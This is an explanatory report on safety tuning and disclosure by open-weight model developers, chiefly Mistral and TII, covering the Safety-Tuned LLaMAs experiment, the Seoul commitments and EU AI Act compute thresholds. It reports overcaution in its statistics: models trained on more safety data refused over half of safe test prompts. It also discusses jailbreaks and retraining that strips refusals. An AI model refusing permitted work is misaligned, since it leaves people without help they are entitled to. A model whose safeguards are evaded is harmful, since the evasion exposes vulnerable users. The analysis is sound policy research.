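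The team began with 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. To make safety examples, they took 2,000 hostile questions from Anthropic's public red-teaming data and used GPT-3.5 to turn each one into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They also used GPT-3.5 to write the safe answers, most of them refusals, and reviewed these by hand. They then fine-tuned three base models, Meta's original LLaMA 7B and 13B and TII's Falcon 7B, on the general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples.

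Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked themselves. Automatic scoring showed that harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Falcon 7B followed a similar pattern. The model's general abilities hardly changed:

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Share of training examples | BoolQ (reading comprehension) | PIQA (physical common sense) | Answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model |
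|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.16% | 79.65% | 30.17% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.88% | 79.65% | 31.17% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.13% | 79.54% | 34.17% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.16% | 79.33% | 30.83% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.09% | 79.33% | 33.00% |

Over-refusal, however, increased as the researchers added more safety examples. They tested the models on 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of them. They did not report a sharp threshold. Some over-refusal had probably begun by 500 examples, because in blind comparisons the researchers often preferred the answers of the model without safety data to those of the safety-tuned models. But 500 to 1,000 examples made the model much safer, so there was little reason to use as many as 2,000.

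Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data contained too few harmless requests that look dangerous. Ai2 later included such requests in its recipe for OLMo 2, and the safety examples did little or no harm to the model's other skills. The loss of usefulness therefore seems to depend on how much safety data a developer uses and what it contains. Llama 2's refusals deserved criticism, but they are a weak argument for leaving safety data out altogether.

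The experiment has limits. An OpenAI classifier scored some of the results, even though an OpenAI model had also written the training answers. The test prompts were plain requests, and the researchers expected skilled attackers to find jailbreaks. The form of the training examples also mattered. Models trained on dangerous questions complied with dangerous instructions more often than models trained on instructions, so a team in a hurry could easily get a weaker result. The researchers did not test whether larger models need more examples.

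### Does retraining make refusals pointless?

Refusals are pointless only against people willing to retrain the model to remove them, and most deployers and home users will never do that.

The claim that refusals are useless depends on deployers being able to remove them easily. But if they can, a cautious model takes very little control away from them, which also undermines the rest of the argument for user control. Mistral already publishes the base version of many of its models, so a company that wants to write its own policy from scratch can start with one of those. Removing refusals may be easy for a laboratory and difficult for a small publisher of crime fiction, in which case both objections to refusals are partly true but weaker than they sound.

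### Defaults and people with no deployer

The crime publisher's case shows that the disagreement is about who should have to do the extra work: everyone who wants protection and has to add it to a permissive model, or everyone who finds a cautious model's refusals annoying and has to remove them.

These burdens are unequal because missing safeguards are harder to notice than excessive ones. A publisher whose model refuses to write a murder scene will find out quickly, but a charity whose chatbot has no safeguards may not find out until a suicidal person asks it about methods. There is therefore a good case for including safeguards by default, at least for requests that nearly every deployer would refuse.

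Mensch's division of responsibility also has a gap. He held the maker of the application responsible, but someone who downloads a small model to a home computer isn't using an application in his sense. The developer doesn't know the context and there is no deployer who does, so a user who asks how to kill his wife also decides whether to install a filter.

Google responds to that request with a hotline, a restriction that 404 Media said people have largely accepted. A model could likewise offer a hotline and decline to plan the murder without losing anything a legitimate user wants.

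A supporter of user control might answer that adults are responsible for what they do with software they install on their own machines. This is reasonable when the only person at risk is a competent adult who understands what he has installed. It doesn't cover the wife, or a teenager using a parent's computer.

Mistral's reply focuses on the benefits of open weights. When the company released Large 4, Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, said he would not be comfortable "living in a world in which open weights do not exist". He also said that access to a model cannot be contained after release. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* added that this protects users from being cut off but also lets anyone use the model. According to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*, Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at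 the security company Sophos, said that advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from.

Pilling and Mensch both call for monitoring, but only the person running a downloaded copy can monitor it. A bank can assign a team to do this, while a home user would have to monitor his own use.

Large 4 is too big for a home computer, so the problem of people using a model without a deployer mostly concerns small models. But Mistral's clearest published refusal figure is for Large 4. In a small LessWrong study, Ministral 8B refused fewer harmful requests than the larger Mistral models, although people are much more likely to run it on a laptop.

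### How much time would a safety test have taken?

The three founders set up Mistral on 28 April 2023 and released Mistral 7B five months later, on 27 September. Mistral AI says the model took "three months of intense work", in which the company assembled its team, rebuilt its training software and designed a data-processing system from scratch. People working that fast could easily have put off everything that wasn't needed for a good benchmark score.

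Mistral could hardly have released anything in September if it had tried to match Meta's safety programme for Llama 2, which involved hundreds of red teamers.

A documented test is a much smaller job. Röttger compiled and published his list within about three days of the release. Suppose Mistral had written 200 harmful requests, generated the answers overnight, and asked two employees to label every answer. At a minute per answer, each employee would have needed 3 hours and 20 minutes. With a day to write the requests and another to write up the results, the whole test would have taken less than a week, and it could have run while other people prepared the release.

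Mistral published its guardrail prompt about a week after the release and its own test of that prompt soon afterwards, so doing the same work first would have delayed the model by perhaps two weeks at most. The instruct model was only a "quick demonstration", so Mistral could have released the base model on time and held the instruct model back until the test was done.

A two-week delay might have mattered, since a small model that leads its class can lose its lead at any moment. Investors were also watching. On 10 December, less than eleven weeks after the release, Mistral announced a second funding round of €385 million at a valuation of over €2 billion. A start-up in that position has reasons to hurry, but it's hard to believe that two weeks would have decided the outcome.

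Adding safety examples to the instruct model's training would have taken slightly longer, because someone would have had to write or generate several hundred of them and check the answers. The extra training would have been almost negligible. In the set-up that Bianchi and colleagues used, training on 20,000 examples took about 625 model updates, and 1,000 safety examples would have added about 31.

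By 2026 Mistral was willing to schedule outside tests before releasing the weights of Large 4. It continued training the model during the three weeks of testing, so the tests may not have delayed the release. Safety testing can run alongside work that a developer has to do anyway.

### What would safety tuning have cost?

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, at a valuation of about €240 million, before it released a model. Röttger cited Mistral's funding when he criticised its silence about safety. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion, about 29 times as much, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The Straits Times described the round as Europe's biggest technology fund-raising ever.

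The experiments in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* needed two workstation graphics cards. Beyond that, the work mostly took people's time. Checking 1,000 examples at two minutes each would take one person about 33 hours, or roughly a working week. A far more ambitious effort, with ten people working for a month at €10,000 each, would have cost €100,000, about a thousandth of Mistral's seed round.

In the summer of 2023, however, Mistral was probably shorter of researchers' time than of money. It was still hiring, and a good researcher who spent two weeks on refusals would have been unavailable for the data pipeline. Mistral also wanted to show what anyone could do with public instruction datasets, and Bianchi and colleagues knew of no public dataset designed for safety tuning at the time. Mistral would have had to make its own, and unless it published the examples, the demonstration would no longer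 have used only public data.

Training on data made for another purpose worked less well than using examples made for the task. The researchers tested MPT-7B-Chat, which is a sibling of the MosaicML model and was trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, its answers to malicious instructions averaged 1.65, against 1.22 for LLaMA trained with 500 purpose-made examples. MPT-7B-Chat refused many requests, but it often replied that it did not understand the question, a response it learned from its training data.

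This excuse weakened almost immediately because Bianchi and colleagues released their data and code, which gave even small teams a free starting set of safety examples. Ai2 and the Apertus project later trained for safety and published the results, though neither has anything like Mistral's investor funding.

A lack of resources is an even less convincing explanation for Falcon, since TII could afford thousands of GPUs to train the 180B model. The explanation is most believable for volunteers and very small groups who adapt other people's models, though the Zephyr team gave helpfulness rather than cost as its reason.

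Cost explains very little of Mistral's minimal safety tuning today. According to Mistral AI, the company trained Large 4 on 3,800 processors for two months, or roughly 5.5 million processor-hours. Running a safety test for four weeks without a break on one of the model card's eight-processor set-ups would use about a thousandth of that. Large-scale safety tuning, careful human review and outside red teaming would cost a good deal more.

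### Do the same reasons excuse saying so little?

If Mistral was right in 2023, and a model without safety tuning was the best thing to give developers, then those developers needed more information about its behaviour, because they had to build all the protection themselves. A deployer choosing a filter wants to know whether the model fails mostly on fraud or on self-harm, and whether it fails more often in French than in English. The argument for user control can justify a model that refuses nothing, but it is also an argument for reporting these failures in the model card.

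A tight release schedule also can't justify nondisclosure for long. Proper testing takes days, but a developer can write in a minute that nobody has tested the model. Cost doesn't justify it either, since a developer has already paid for any tests it has run and can disclose for free that it has run none. Nous Research and the Zephyr team both chose to have their models refuse few requests and told users so on release.

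Some secrecy is better justified. A developer shouldn't publish working instructions for a nerve agent to prove that its model can write them, but it can still publish the failure rate, the number of prompts and a description of the method. Competition and the risk of copyright claims may explain why a company doesn't describe its training data, though this is an inference about Mistral's motives. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the data for either the base model or the fine-tuned one. Stanford CRFM also gave Mistral a zero on whether it names its web crawler and explains how websites can opt out, which would have taken almost no effort to write down. Competition and copyright risk are weak reasons for withholding the results of a safety test.

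Mistral argued in its founding post that open models let public institutions and private companies audit AI systems for flaws, which would be something like a substitute for disclosure. This has turned out to be partly true. Röttger's list was such an audit, as were the later tests of Pixtral and Ministral. But without documented data, outsiders can't check whether the test questions were already in the training data, or whether a refusal was deliberate. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same index on the day Mistral released Large 3, made the stronger objection that real performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data. That goes too far, since outsiders have measured refusal rates on many models whose data they have never seen.

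Outside audits also begin after the release, when nobody can recall the weights, and auditing a model the size of Large 4 takes expensive hardware. Only the developer can report results before the release.

Mistral had a chance to explain what it does through the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted the company many times and that Mistral, unlike most of the others, had decided not to answer its questionnaire. Mistral may have had good objections to the questions, but it could have sent those in along with an account of how it tests models that other people will run.

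## What do public commitments and the law require of these developers?

In May 2024, Mistral promised the British and South Korean governments that it would publish a safety framework. Since August 2025, EU law has also required developers of general-purpose models to document those models. Mistral had not promised to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire.

### The Seoul commitments

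On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list includes Mistral AI, Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes Falcon. It also includes G42, a technology company also based in Abu Dhabi but separate from TII.

A policy database reproduces the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to:

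1. assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it;
3. explain how its safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or releasing it;
5. be open about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit.

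The commitments don't rule out publishing a model's weights, but doing so makes them harder to meet. Suppose a developer decides that no model should enable an untrained person to break into a hospital's network. It can count refusals and filters as safeguards if it serves the model from its own machines, but if it publishes the weights, it has to consider what the model can do after someone trains the refusals out, because the commitments cover "foreseeable use and misuse" and this misuse is foreseeable.

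The signatories also agreed to red-team their models and to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. TII released Falcon 3 seven months later with a model card that had no section on risks. That probably didn't breach the commitments, which apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, because a 7-billion-parameter Falcon is far less capable than those. It is less clear whether the commitments cover Mistral Large 4, which rivals the most advanced models in some cyber skills but not in general ability.

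### Who published a framework?

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the promises, gave the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine days later, it reported that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

As of December 2025, Mistral and TII had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a safety policy, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four other companies were in the same position, while twelve, including G42 and Cohere, had published policies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and recommended that it publish a full one. That wording leaves open whether Mistral has a partial framework, but the grade suggests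 that any such document is weak. The index doesn't cover TII, so METR's list is the latest evidence about it.

Both developers could have published a framework even if they had no frontier models, as G42 and Cohere did when they were hardly at the frontier either. They would still have had something to write about, because a developer can state how far its models are from each threshold and how it will check the next model. METR offers an example for "pre-frontier" developers. Developers can also get help with the writing. Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the risk-management organisation he founded, co-wrote G42's framework.

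A framework from Mistral might not have been very informative, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Companies can also change their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

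Even so, if Mistral had published a framework with a threshold for cyber risk, outsiders could have asked whether Large 4 was above or below it. Because it published no such threshold, outsiders have only its decision to release the model to go on.

### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act binds any developer that makes a model available in the EU, including TII. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25.

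Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation that the authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The Act waives the first two requirements for a model released under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The other two still apply. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) likewise exempts such models from its transparency measures but not its copyright measures. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

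None of the four duties requires a model to refuse anything, so a developer can comply fully with the first tier of the Act while stating that its models are not tuned for safety. In October 2025, two months after the duties took effect, Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* still described the company's downloadable models as "not tuned for safety as we want to empower users" to refine moderation themselves. This description was perhaps too sweeping, since outsiders had found that some of the models refused quite a lot of requests.

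As a side effect of the open-source exemption, a business that builds on an exempt model has less right to an explanation than one that builds on a closed model, even though it has to provide more of the protection itself.

To see which tier a model belongs in, one can estimate its training computation with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights. Applied to token counts that the developers have published, this gives:

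| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| DBRX | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All four fall between the two thresholds. They raise few legal difficulties for now, either because they are open enough or because they were released before August 2025 and so have until August 2027 to comply.

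Groups that adapt someone else's model usually have even fewer obligations. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Zephyr's fine-tuning of Mistral 7B would have used far less than that. A small team can therefore remove refusals from a model and publish the result without taking on any of the four duties.

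### Mistral's signature and the label on Large 3

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Signing is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties whether or not they sign. Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

According to the European Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The copyright chapter requires signatories to respect websites' instructions to crawlers and name a contact for complaints, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Stanford CRFM had given Mistral a zero for not naming its crawler or explaining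 how to opt out, so Mistral's signature ought to make a visible difference here.

How much of the Code applies to Mistral depends on how its models are classified. Mistral's governance page lists both versions of Large 3 as "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. The label is plausible. Mistral says the model has 41 billion active parameters, so training would have reached the threshold of 10^25 operations only after about 41 trillion tokens. The company used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If each ran at 20 to 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, reaching the threshold would have taken between three and six months. Mistral hasn't said how long training took, so outsiders can't confirm the label.

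Mistral Large 3 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, so it should also qualify for the open-source exemption. Mistral still offers a documentation archive, which is more than the exemption requires, but the European Open Source AI Index found that the model card on Hugging Face only pointed to a company blog post.

### Does Large 4's licence qualify for the exemption?

Mistral released Large 4 under its own Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, anyone may use, modify, adapt and commercialise the model, but a company that sells access to it as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. A cloud company would need such an agreement to rent Large 4 out to hospitals, though a hospital could run the model for its own staff without one.

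The Act's exemption requires a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires users to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses. The hosting clause in Mistral's licence closely fits that description, even though the licence permits all four activities for nearly everyone. The guidelines aren't law, and a court could read the Act differently, but Mistral would be unwise to rely on that.

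Mistral has used restrictive licences before. Its *Model weights* page lists Ministral 8B, Mistral Large and Pixtral Large under a research licence, which the guidelines would also exclude. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) withheld all rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. The terms for Large 4 are more generous than the 2025 licence to large companies that want to run the model themselves, but both restrict commercial use in a way that free and open-source licences don't.

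The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions meant to protect public safety, so Falcon's acceptable use policy might not disqualify it. But TII has the right to change that policy at any time, which makes the question harder to answer.

If Large 4 doesn't qualify, Mistral must provide the full documentation even if the model is an ordinary general-purpose one. A company that builds a product on the downloaded weights would then be legally entitled to information from Mistral about the model's capabilities and limitations.

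### How much computation did Large 4 take?

Whether Large 4 also has safety duties depends mainly on whether its training passed 10^25 operations. Mistral's launch statement gave 49 billion active parameters, as The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports, while the model card published with the weights gives about 52 billion. With 52 billion:

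10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 billion) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

With 49 billion parameters, the threshold would be 34 trillion training tokens. The launch coverage gives no token count. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on fewer tokens than that, about 15 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more, about 36 trillion.

The hardware provides a second estimate. The Tribune reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, and the company has said that this took two months. The Turkish newspaper report *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor* in Yeniçağ also gives two months, with a rounder figure of 4,000 processors. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly its rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the maximum for the whole run is:

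3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations

Real training runs achieve only part of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A range of 20 to 40% is reasonable.

| Share of maximum speed | Estimated operations | Tokens this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 32 trillion |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 47 trillion |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 63 trillion |

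This estimate relies on press figures and an assumed chip speed. It suggests that Large 4 is more likely to be above the threshold than below it, but the margin is small. If "two months" meant 50 days, Mistral would have had to run its chips at about 24% of maximum speed to reach 10^25, and training a large mixture-of-experts model could easily fall short of that. The bottom row also implies far more training text than most developers report, which makes the lower half of the range more believable.

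Two other factors raise the estimate. If Mistral did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have worked up to twice as fast. Under the Act, training compute also includes all the computation that goes into training, such as fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, so it includes the reinforcement learning that Mistral continued after the October preview.

Mistral knows how much compute it used to train Large 4. The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the training compute threshold, or of learning that it will. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. News.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how Large 4 is classified.

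The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists other factors that affect systemic risk, including how the developer distributes the model, whether people can remove its safeguards, and whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Large 4 is a strong candidate for designation on all three.

### What systemic risk would add

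A provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains how to do this. A signatory writes a safety framework, much like the one promised in Seoul, and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release.

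European rules come closest to requiring safety tuning in this chapter, which gives training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safeguard. Safeguards should also be robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This standard is hard to meet for an open-weight model because attackers can get past even defences designed to resist tampering. A developer would have to show that the model isn't dangerous without its refusals, remove the dangerous knowledge before training, or keep the weights private.

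The chapter focuses on four large-scale risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Most of the problems outsiders found in Mistral's models, such as advice on suicide or on killing a spouse, are not among them. A model that satisfies the chapter could therefore still need a filter before a charity used it with vulnerable people.

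Mistral released Large 4 in stages, which is some of what the chapter recommends. That doesn't show that Mistral thinks the model poses systemic risk, since a careful company might do the same for any model with strong cyber skills.

The launch coverage mentions no safety framework or model report for Large 4. Mistral could have sent both to the AI Office without publishing them, because the Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Not publishing a framework breaks the Seoul promise, but it does not prove a breach of EU law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to punish such a breach with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

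### US state laws

The main American state laws leave these developers out almost entirely. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds. By the estimate above, training Large 4 took between a tenth and a fifth of SB 53's computation threshold.

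Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under these laws. Databricks earns far more than $500 million a year, but training DBRX took only about a fortieth of the required computation. The laws also do little to check the smaller models that people run on their own laptops, because a 7-billion-parameter model would remain far below the computation threshold even after years of steady growth in training runs.
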